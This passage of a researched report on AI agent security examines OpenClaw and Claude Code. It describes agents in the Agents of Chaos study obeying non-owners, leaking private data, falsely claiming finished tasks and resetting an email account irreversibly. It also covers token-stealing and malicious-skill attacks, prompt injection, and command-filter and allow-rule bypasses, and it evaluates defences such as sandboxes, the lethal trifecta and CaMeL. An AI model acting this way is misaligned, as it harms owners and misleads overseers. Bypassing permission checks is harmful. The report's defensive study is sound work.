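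Larger numbers appeared later. The press report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* took its figure from SecurityScorecard's count. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* cites a public list with 250,586 entries. A figure of 500,000 has also circulated, but it does not come from the Censys, Bitsight or SecurityScorecard reports. A list that keeps old entries can only grow, so totals like these are a poor measure of how many gateways are running. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a more useful number, the 63,070 instances that Censys confirmed were responding on 31 March. CyberDesserts calls this a sharp fall from the February peak and credits public scrutiny and changes by operators, but some of the apparent fall may reflect stricter counting.

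#### Reachable, unprotected and exploitable

All these totals count gateways that a stranger can reach, but not necessarily use. Censys found that most of the instances it saw still required a token. None of the four companies published a count of gateways that let anyone in without one. To get that count, a researcher may have to try logging in to other people's computers, and Cruz says he experimented only on his own. Requiring a token also provides little protection if the token is one letter long and an attacker can keep guessing.

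SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the OpenClaw instances it found as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on the machine. It names three published flaws, and as it describes them, none lets a stranger in merely by connecting. One requires the user to click a link, another involves a malicious project path in the Mac app, and the third is an escape from the Docker sandbox. The 35.4% is better read as the share of gateways running outdated software, which is still a security problem.

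Honeypots, fake gateways that security researchers set up to see who attacks them, also inflate the totals. Modat identified one among its panels. SecurityScorecard says its finds were not honeypots but does not explain how it ruled them out. Cruz quotes a honeypot operator who saw the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and tried to get past the gateway's login.

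The scans also can't show what share of users exposed OpenClaw, because nobody knows how many people had installed it. Scanners can't see a gateway left on loopback, so they miss careful users. Modat comes closest to measuring the share. Of the 1,487 machines it found announcing OpenClaw through the local-network discovery feature, only 88, or 6%, had a control panel open to the internet. But these announcements are meant to stay on the local network, so a machine whose announcements reach an outside scanner is already unusual.

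The discovery feature was on by default, and on a café's Wi-Fi it could reveal the computer's name, some of its file paths and the port for remote logins to everyone nearby. These details could help someone plan an attack but would not by themselves let anyone in.

The scans found tens of thousands of gateways online, even though the default kept ordinary installations off the internet. Docker's looser default can explain only some of them. This fits the prediction that people will change a strict setting when it blocks something they want. The scans provide no evidence about other loose defaults, such as the missing sandbox, because these can't be seen from outside.

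### A flaw that the local address did not stop

CVE-2026-25253 endangered even users who had left the OpenClaw gateway on loopback. When a user clicked an attacker's malicious link, the user's browser connected to a gateway the attacker controlled and sent it the login token. With the token, the attacker could take over the agent and run commands on the user's machine. Loopback didn't prevent this because the attacker worked through the user's browser, which could already reach the local gateway.

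Ying and colleagues attribute the flaw to OpenClaw's lenient treatment of local connections. That seems to be only part of the explanation, since the attack stole a token and so threatened even users who had set one. The more immediate fault was that the browser would send the token to an address the attacker supplied. Users could not reasonably have been expected to fix that by changing a setting.

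The maintainers patched the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, eleven days before SecurityScorecard's report, but the patch protected only people who updated. Of the 23,505 control panels whose names SecurityScorecard recorded, 78% still had the name Clawdbot or Moltbot, which dates them to before the fix. Their owners were still running versions with the flaw in February.

### Malicious skills

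Attackers could also persuade users to install malicious code, which did not require finding an exposed gateway. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that the group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills on ClawHub, the project's marketplace, all uploaded within days. The skills were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency and infected the computers of people who installed them.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent platforms, reports that the company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Later reporting put the total at 1,184, but the later searches covered more ground, so the two totals don't give a growth rate. Both count uploads rather than victims, and the number of installs can vary widely from one skill to another.

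Responsibility is more mixed here than for the network address. Each victim chose to install something, but the project had set up a marketplace where anyone could publish without a code review, and a skill could run programs with the agent's access to files and the internet. The maintainers told users to install plugins, which run inside the gateway, only from sources they trust. That is sound advice for programmers, but someone who wants her receipts filed has no practical way to follow it, and she could reasonably take a listing in the project's own marketplace as an endorsement.

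Attackers exploited the project's name changes too. Within days they registered look-alike web addresses and published a copy of the code repository under a nearly identical name. Cruz also recounts that during the change to Moltbot, strangers took Steinberger's old account names within seconds, though he later got them back. A person could therefore install the wrong program before any of OpenClaw's own defaults took effect.

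### One trusted operator

The maintainers answer many complaints by saying that people were using the software for something it was not built to do. OpenClaw (2026) recommends one user per machine and one gateway for that user. If several people need an agent, it recommends giving each a separate server, or at least a separate operating system account. In a security policy with lines dating from 30 January, OpenClaw (2026) excluded public internet exposure and prompt injection from the scope of vulnerability reports.

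This model determines which reports count as flaws. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that by 30 April the project had received 1,309 reports and closed 746 as invalid. His examples of worthless reports include "if I already have the token I can do bad things". He has a point, since no patch can stop a program that runs commands for its owner from also running them for a thief who has the owner's token.

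The trust model was less definite in January than the maintainers later made it sound. Their advice of 12 January gave the owner the most trust, approved friends "limited trust" and strangers none. It also included settings for group chats and an example of an agent for a family. By 10 March, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) opened with a warning that its guidance assumed one trusted operator per gateway. Someone who had shared an agent with friends in January was using it in a way the maintainers themselves had described.

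### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

Steinberger complained most strongly about *Agents of Chaos*, a February study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. The team set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The team reports at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed private information and sometimes claimed to have finished tasks when they had not.

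In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret. After it revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice. The agent then reset the account, which damaged its owner's setup and left the agent without access to its mail.

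According to Steinberger, the team ran the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access, no sandbox and the guardrails disabled, then presented the results as what users get by default. He says the paper now includes a short acknowledgement.

The current version of the paper supports much of this. Shapira and colleagues write that, in contrast to the defaults, the agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and no restrictions on tools. They also acknowledge not following OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to the agent, and they call the result "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system." The abstract mentions none of this and refers to vulnerabilities in "realistic deployment settings", so someone who read only the abstract would get the impression Steinberger objects to.

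He leaves out some facts that count against his complaint. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, and its web interface required a token. In that respect the experiment was more cautious than a normal installation, which the team notes can by default reach everything on the owner's computer. The agents ran without a tool sandbox, but that was OpenClaw's default at launch. The paper is unclear about whether the agents' ability to rewrite their own instructions was a departure from OpenClaw. It lists this ability among the researchers' changes, but a paragraph earlier it describes it as part of OpenClaw.

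The study therefore can't show how often a default installation fails, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Its results apply most directly when several users share one agent, as the January advice allowed for. Administrator rights probably made some of the damage worse, but they don't explain why an agent took orders from someone who was not its owner and who, in the case of the email account, only kept asking.

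## What do people do with permission prompts and access settings?

Unlike OpenClaw, Claude Code first shipped with manual approval as its default. Many users have found ways to avoid answering prompts one by one, so people don't always keep the settings a product comes with.

### Approvals and saved rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The post announced that an automatic check would replace manual approval as the default for individual and team subscribers. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

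The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command that lists files and people who work in bypass mode every day. The 25% is a better measure of habits, although heavy users count for more because they contribute more sessions. The other three quarters of interactive sessions did not start in bypass mode.

The allow rules are more worrying because they are so broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote one that allows almost any command. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

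An outside check by the security company UpGuard (2026) found the same kind of rules, but fewer of them, in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program without asking, and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding an action. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each file covers one project and a user may have many. Programmers also usually keep these files out of public repositories, so those who published them may not be typical.

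UpGuard also traces many of the rules to suggestions from Claude Code itself. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. The suggested rule can allow Python to run with any arguments, and a user who accepts it loosens the default.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

An allow rule for Python matches any command that starts Python, whatever program it then runs. That program can delete a folder, read a file of passwords, send the passwords to a web address, or start a shell and run any other command. An agent that would have to ask before using the ordinary delete command can therefore delete the same files without asking by writing a three-line Python program. It is then limited only by the permissions of the user's account and by any sandbox around it.

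Some less obvious commands have the same problem. According to UpGuard, 29% of the settings files allowed `find`, which searches folders but also has an option to run another command on whatever it finds. Few people who approve a search would expect it to run other commands.

Programmers have a good reason to save such rules. Someone testing code may run Python dozens of times an hour with different files and arguments, and a rule for one exact command would not match the next. Narrow rules can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a flaw that let a command using the harmless `echo` get past both the allow rules and the prompt. It also lists a user's report that Claude Code read files in a forbidden credentials folder by using a different tool from the one the rule covered.

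A prompt before each outgoing message would offer little protection if the agent could also run Python on a computer that stored the login for the messaging account. The agent could use a program to send messages without the user ever seeing the prompt.

### More automatic approval with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 before the change of default, describes how people's supervision of Claude Code changes over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

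Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the most frequent users may have wanted more automation from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users gradually finding the setting they preferred.

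People's reasons for interrupting also suggest that interrupting does little for security. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Someone watching can stop a clumsy code rewrite halfway through, but she can't recall an email, and an agent can read a password file before she can react.

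For an interruption to work, the agent also has to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had relied on an instruction to the model rather than an enforced permission prompt.

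### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An approval rate doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous request. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

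The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
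| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. Adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automatic check is better than constant approval, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

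Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. By the end, testers were refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, which is 3% of the time. However, Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session, or how many testers got past 50 prompts. If people who clicked quickly also saw more prompts, some of the decline reflects a change in which testers remained rather than fatigue.

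The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own files to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe to break. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder, and these testers were professionals. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a programmer would stop an agent from deleting her own work. The setting less easily explains the gap of 75 percentage points on commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

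The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the automatic check would have blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published when announcing the feature that won, alongside a claim that business users who adopt the feature ship about 25% more code changes. The result would be much more convincing if someone else repeated the experiment with harmless commands included and people working on their own projects.

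### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

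They pay closer attention to some requests than to others, often sensibly. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Most also said they would never let an agent see sensitive data (61.7%), or give it email or other personal information (58.9%) or administrator rights (56.1%). Most of these professionals would therefore refuse the access that the question about the iPad requires.

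Their settings probably don't match these limits. A developer who would never knowingly show an agent her passwords may still have a saved rule that lets any Python program read them. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were also more willing to grant read-only access. That is reasonable as protection against accidental damage, but an agent with read-only access can still pick up secrets and planted instructions.

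Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about inattention in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. They found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. This figure makes developers sound more careless than they are, because one kind out of seven is enough to count. For any single kind, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

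Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because reviewers can return to it later as a list of changes. When answering a prompt, the developer has to predict what a command will do while in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected such lists of changes were also more careful about four of the seven kinds of action.

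Developers who knew about the dangers were not more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't say what causes it, and it seems unlikely that reading about incidents makes people careless. But the result is a reason to doubt that warnings alone will make users careful, an idea that Singapore's advice to OpenClaw users partly relies on.

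Few developers could trace a bad approval afterwards. Although 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, only 20% log or audit what their agents do.

Both studies rely on volunteers describing their own habits. Wu and colleagues discarded most of their 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. They did not ask about allow rules, so "often" may mean different things to people who have silenced the routine prompts and people who still see all of them. Neither survey can confirm the rates in Anthropic's data, but together they suggest that inattention also happens outside paid experiments.

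### What OpenClaw users wrote on Reddit

OpenClaw has no equivalent of Anthropic's usage figures, but its users often write about it. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They used a language model to select 73,093 first-person accounts and label them by what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. A researcher then read 240 excerpts closely to see how people described their experience.

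Most posts were about whether the agent worked, what it could do by itself and what it cost. Access, oversight and the difficulty of getting started together made up 28%. In the excerpts about autonomy, people kept giving the agent more access. One user with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web as other people's agents did, and another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Other people set limits first, for example by running OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't access their own files.

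These examples fit the argument that people want broad access, but they don't show how commonly users widen or narrow it. The finding that users widened their agents' access comes from the close reading, which covered only 40 excerpts about autonomy. Ma and colleagues also counted posts rather than people, so one enthusiast could be counted many times.

Ma and colleagues' figures on risk need similar care. Writers got what they wanted in only 10.7% of the 1,026 posts whose main outcome was exposure to risk, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did a task. But a post about being exposed is unlikely to report that everything was secure, so the first figure was almost bound to be low. The excerpts mostly described access that people had granted and worried about, rather than damage they had suffered. One excerpt, which Ma and colleagues quote as an example of a default that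 shipped open, repeated the claim that OpenClaw's gateway is open to the whole internet by default, which was wrong for ordinary installations.

The posts are more informative about prompts. People were annoyed when they had to approve something they had already asked for, or when they got a request where they couldn't answer it. One person wanted to know how to stop repeated permission prompts on a Mac Mini for steps in a task they had assigned, though these may have come from the computer itself and not OpenClaw. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. A more contented user had one rule, that the agent sends nothing without a human's approval. In the iPad example, that rule would produce a single prompt, just before the agent replies to the brother.

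### Carelessness, trust or badly chosen prompts?

Users who approve 97% of permission prompts could still be very careful. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer who rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%, and someone who approved prompts without reading them would approve 100%. We can only distinguish the two by knowing what people do when a request is dangerous, so Anthropic's experiment matters more than its approval rate.

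Trust in the agent is often justified. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has good evidence that the next one will be harmless too. But that evidence comes from the agent's ordinary behaviour and is of little use in predicting an attack. An instruction planted in a web page would produce one more prompt after a long run of harmless ones, when the testers were least attentive.

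Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they are not simply careless. A plan describes everything the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. An individual prompt may show her a line of shell code in the middle of a task she has already approved. However, people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which takes no knowledge of security. The 39% is therefore evidence that users will read and refuse some requests, but not that they would recognise a dangerous one.

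Refusing a prompt can also take more effort than approving it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops its turn when the user answers "no" without a comment in the main conversation. To refuse and keep the agent working, the user has to write a comment, while approving takes one click.

People's decisions also depend on what the prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose harm may not be visible in the final step. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it as `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name looks innocent, so even an attentive reader would have no reason to refuse.

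One study divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests, half of them malicious. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A prompt that stated the combined consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, had the lowest rate, 24.2%, though that last improvement could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, but only from 91.7% to 85.8%.

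Real users would probably do worse, because hardly anyone faces an attack in half of their prompts. More informative prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the most informative one. At 50 prompts a day, the extra time would total about 14 minutes, and people would soon start skimming again. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks much less often.

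Badly chosen prompts seem to be the best explanation for most of this behaviour, including much of the carelessness. People refuse plans, pay more attention to requests to delete than to requests to read, and catch more unsafe requests when the prompt explains them. They do badly when a product asks the same kind of question about every minor step. It would be a mistake to read their approvals as considered decisions about access. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

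### People without a technical background

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who work with software. In another study, Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. That is a different question from whether they can judge the agent's permission requests.

Yan has the most direct evidence. In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults from outside the software industry and analysed the results of 113 of them. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and purchases. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the tasks. The prompts described each action in plain language.

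One group in Yan's study approved or refused each action individually. They blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were not just clicking "yes". Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let it read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The 59.6% is much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two results aren't comparable because Yan's participants saw 18 simple prompts, spent about eight seconds on each, and judged actions that were intrusive or wasteful rather than destructive.

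For a second group, a model approved the actions that looked harmless and prompted participants about only ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. These participants approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Both groups saw so few prompts that fatigue may never have set in.

The third group's results matter most for defaults. These 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked about. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had no rules. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unnecessary action without blocking a necessary one, yet 23 of the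 35 chose "ask".

Yan can't tell why people who had chosen to be asked were so ready to agree. The simulation put none of their own money or messages at risk and lasted about eleven minutes. But these participants felt just as much in control as the others, so a vendor that relied on satisfaction surveys would not notice the weaker protection. The result also suggests that vendors can't avoid choosing a default by asking each user during setup. Most people will probably pick the middle option, which postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer.

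### What a representative study would measure

We can't tell from any existing sample how much access the agent on an ordinary household computer has after three months. To find out, researchers would need to recruit a random sample of people who install an agent, including those who soon give up on it. With their consent, they would record the settings on the first day and again after a week, a month and three months. They would also need to record how each setting came about, because a rule that someone wrote by hand means something different from one that the installer set by default or that the agent suggested after the fifth prompt.

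Recording people's settings would not be enough. A sandbox does not protect tax returns kept in the shared folder, and a ban on deleting files may not stop an agent that can delete them by running Python. The study should therefore measure what the agent could do: which files and accounts it could read, whom it could contact, and what share of its actions would run without a prompt. It should also count how many prompts people receive, and occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, along with ordinary requests that look alarming, to measure how often people catch a real problem and how often they block legitimate work.

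Researchers could also test the objection that strict defaults backfire by randomly assigning users a strict or a moderate default, then comparing how much access the two groups' agents had after three months.

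## Which weaknesses can a later version fix, and which belong to the design?

Users can only adjust the controls a product has, so only a new version can fix some weaknesses. Developers can usually correct a wrong default value or a coding error with a small change, but adding a missing boundary inside the program may mean rebuilding part of it. A risk that comes from a function itself remains in every version that keeps that function.

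### Four classes of weakness

An insecure default is the easiest weakness to fix because the safer setting already exists. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent in the style of OpenClaw, has a sandbox that works only on Linux. Its developers ship it switched off to keep the program compatible with Windows and macOS. When Pirch and colleagues switched it on, all five of their attacks on the agent's code, settings and credentials failed. The developers could switch it on by default on Linux in their next release. Users would have to install that release, and some would probably find that tasks involving files outside the sandbox no longer worked. People on Windows and macOS would not benefit until someone wrote a sandbox for their systems.

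OpenClaw's connection to the chat app Telegram contained a coding error. Owners could list approved senders by username, but a Telegram user can give up a username, and whoever claimed it next could then command the agent. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, note that the project's own tests had covered username matching as an intended feature. The developers switched to Telegram's permanent account numbers. That change alone would have locked out everyone listed by username, so they also wrote a repair command that looks up each username and replaces it with the account number. Owners had to install the update and run the command. If someone else had already claimed a listed username, the command would presumably approve that person.

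A missing boundary between users takes more work to fix. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including OpenClaw and Nanobot, with the same language model. In all four, one person who was allowed to message the agent could get it to reveal what another had told it. To prevent this, the runtime would need to keep a separate history and workspace for each person, and only the developers can build that. A couple who share an agent might miss the old behaviour, because the agent could no longer use what one of them had said when answering the other. OpenClaw's maintainers have less reason to build this separation, since they intend each gateway for one trusted operator.

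OpenClaw originally passed its sandbox settings to the container software Docker without checking them, so anyone who could alter those settings could open a way out of the sandbox. OpenClaw later added a check, and Suwansathit and colleagues report that this fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6.

Sometimes the feature itself creates the risk. Suppose a user asks her agent to open a bill and pay it as the bill instructs. An attacker who replaces the bill can choose which account receives the money, and the agent will have done exactly what she asked. The vendor can stop the agent from taking payment details from documents, which removes the feature, or make it ask before paying, which leaves the user to check the account number herself.

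### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues classified the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway accounted for 121 of them, the connections to messaging apps for 119, and the filter that decides which commands may run for 77. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads. Most of the recorded flaws were therefore in ordinary software, which developers know how to fix. But the 11 are a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because the maintainers usually close reports of it unless they show a way past a documented boundary.

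The study's main finding is that OpenClaw had no unified policy about whom or what to trust, and trust was handled separately in each component. Each of the 15 connections to messaging apps had its own check on senders. By February, 13 advisories had recorded the Telegram mistake or one like it, in which the program relied on a name that people can change. Suwansathit and colleagues think one shared check would have prevented all 13.

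The developers also patched three ways around the command filter in three days in February, treating each as a separate bug. All three came from the assumption that a command's text reveals what it will do. For example, the filter blocked a risky option of a sorting program but allowed the option's abbreviation, which the program treats the same way. The patches worked but left the assumption in place. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell to interpret the text. Users would then lose the shell's shortcuts for combining commands.

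Separate checks also let attackers combine flaws. In one case, a tool call could choose the address OpenClaw's software connected to, and the software then sent the gateway's login token there. Someone with the token could rewrite the list of commands that run without approval. None of the advisories was rated critical, but together the flaws let an attacker use the model's output to run any command on the owner's computer. Each component relied on an assumption that was reasonable if the others worked properly, and no single check covered the whole path.

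The developers closed this path too. Suwansathit and colleagues propose going further by checking every request in one place, taking into account whether the owner, the agent or another session started it. Their study makes a good case that the flaws had a common cause, but they did not build this check, so the study can't show how many of the 470 it would have prevented.

### Why prompt injection resists an ordinary patch

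Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could type something that the database would run. Programmers solved this with prepared statements, which define the command first and supply the visitor's text separately, as data that the database never runs.

A language model has no separate channel for data. The runtime joins the user's request, the standing instructions and the email into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A developer can put markers around the email and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers and the warning are also text, and the model follows them only most of the time. Nor can the developer delete every instruction that arrives from outside, because agents need some of them. A skill, for instance, consists largely of instructions that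 somebody else wrote.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, but the record so far supports it. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers who adapted their methods to the defence got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks.

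Better models help. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on a default installation of OpenClaw. All 16 succeeded when the agent ran on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, but only 5 succeeded when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team had not adapted the attacks to the stronger model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. They conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the 5 that worked on both models, but the other 11 suggest that changing only the model can make a default installation considerably safer.

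### Removing one part of the lethal trifecta

Even if a model may obey a planted instruction, the developer can limit its effects. The Frontier Model Forum takes its "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

An email assistant has all three. Suppose the woman who asked about the iPad uses one that can read her whole mailbox and send replies, and the advertisement with the hidden instruction has arrived in her inbox.

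Her first option is to remove the private data. She could give the assistant an empty mailbox of its own and forward it the few messages she wants it to handle. An attacker who planted an instruction in one of those messages would find little to steal, but the assistant could no longer search her old mail for the receipt.

She could instead remove the untrusted content by letting the assistant read mail only from senders she has approved. This would keep the advertisement from the model, but it would also keep out a receipt from a shop she had not thought to approve, or a first message from a new landlord. The advertisement would still get through if her brother forwarded it to ask whether it was a good deal.

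The remaining option is to take away the assistant's means of sending data out. It could write drafts for her to send, but no replies would go out while she is asleep or driving. Answering the iPad question would take her one tap. Removing the "send" function is not enough, though. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link to click, since the web address can contain the stolen text. So the assistant would also have to stop opening web addresses, and she would lose features such as parcel tracking.

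Drafts also rely on the user to read them carefully. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that a planted instruction could hide private information in a reply, in characters that don't appear on the screen. A less drastic limit would let the assistant send messages by itself, but only to people the user has named in her request. This works well for the brother but badly when she asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email, because the stranger may be the attacker.

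For this assistant, restricting what leaves the mailbox takes away the least usefulness, and vendors seem to have reached the same conclusion. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of leak, and he says vendors usually fixed it by blocking the way the data got out. They can't do that for someone who connects tools from several suppliers, since one tool may have access to the private data and another may be able to send it out. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send anything could still delete the user's mail if it has permission to.

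### Planning before reading

Another approach keeps all three parts of the trifecta but stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. This makes it immune to planted instructions but rules out most of what people want from an assistant. A looser design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no to a question, such as whether the document is an invoice. A planted instruction can then change only the answer about the document that contains it.

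CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more flexible. It would handle the question about the iPad roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that searches the mail for the receipt, extracts the name of the iPad and sends that name to the brother.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the matching emails.
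3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the name. The planning model sees neither the emails nor the name.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before it sends the message, it checks that record against the policy for the messaging tool.

The advertisement's instruction to forward ten messages has no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards messages. The advertisement could still cause the second model to return the wrong iPad. The policy is meant to prevent more serious tampering with data. For example, it might require that the recipient's address come from the user and not from an email.

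Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and error pages it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write out alternatives for such events. Roughly half of each plan went unused, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. It was also open to a new trick, in which an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it because the plan included dismissing cookie notices.

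### What the separation costs

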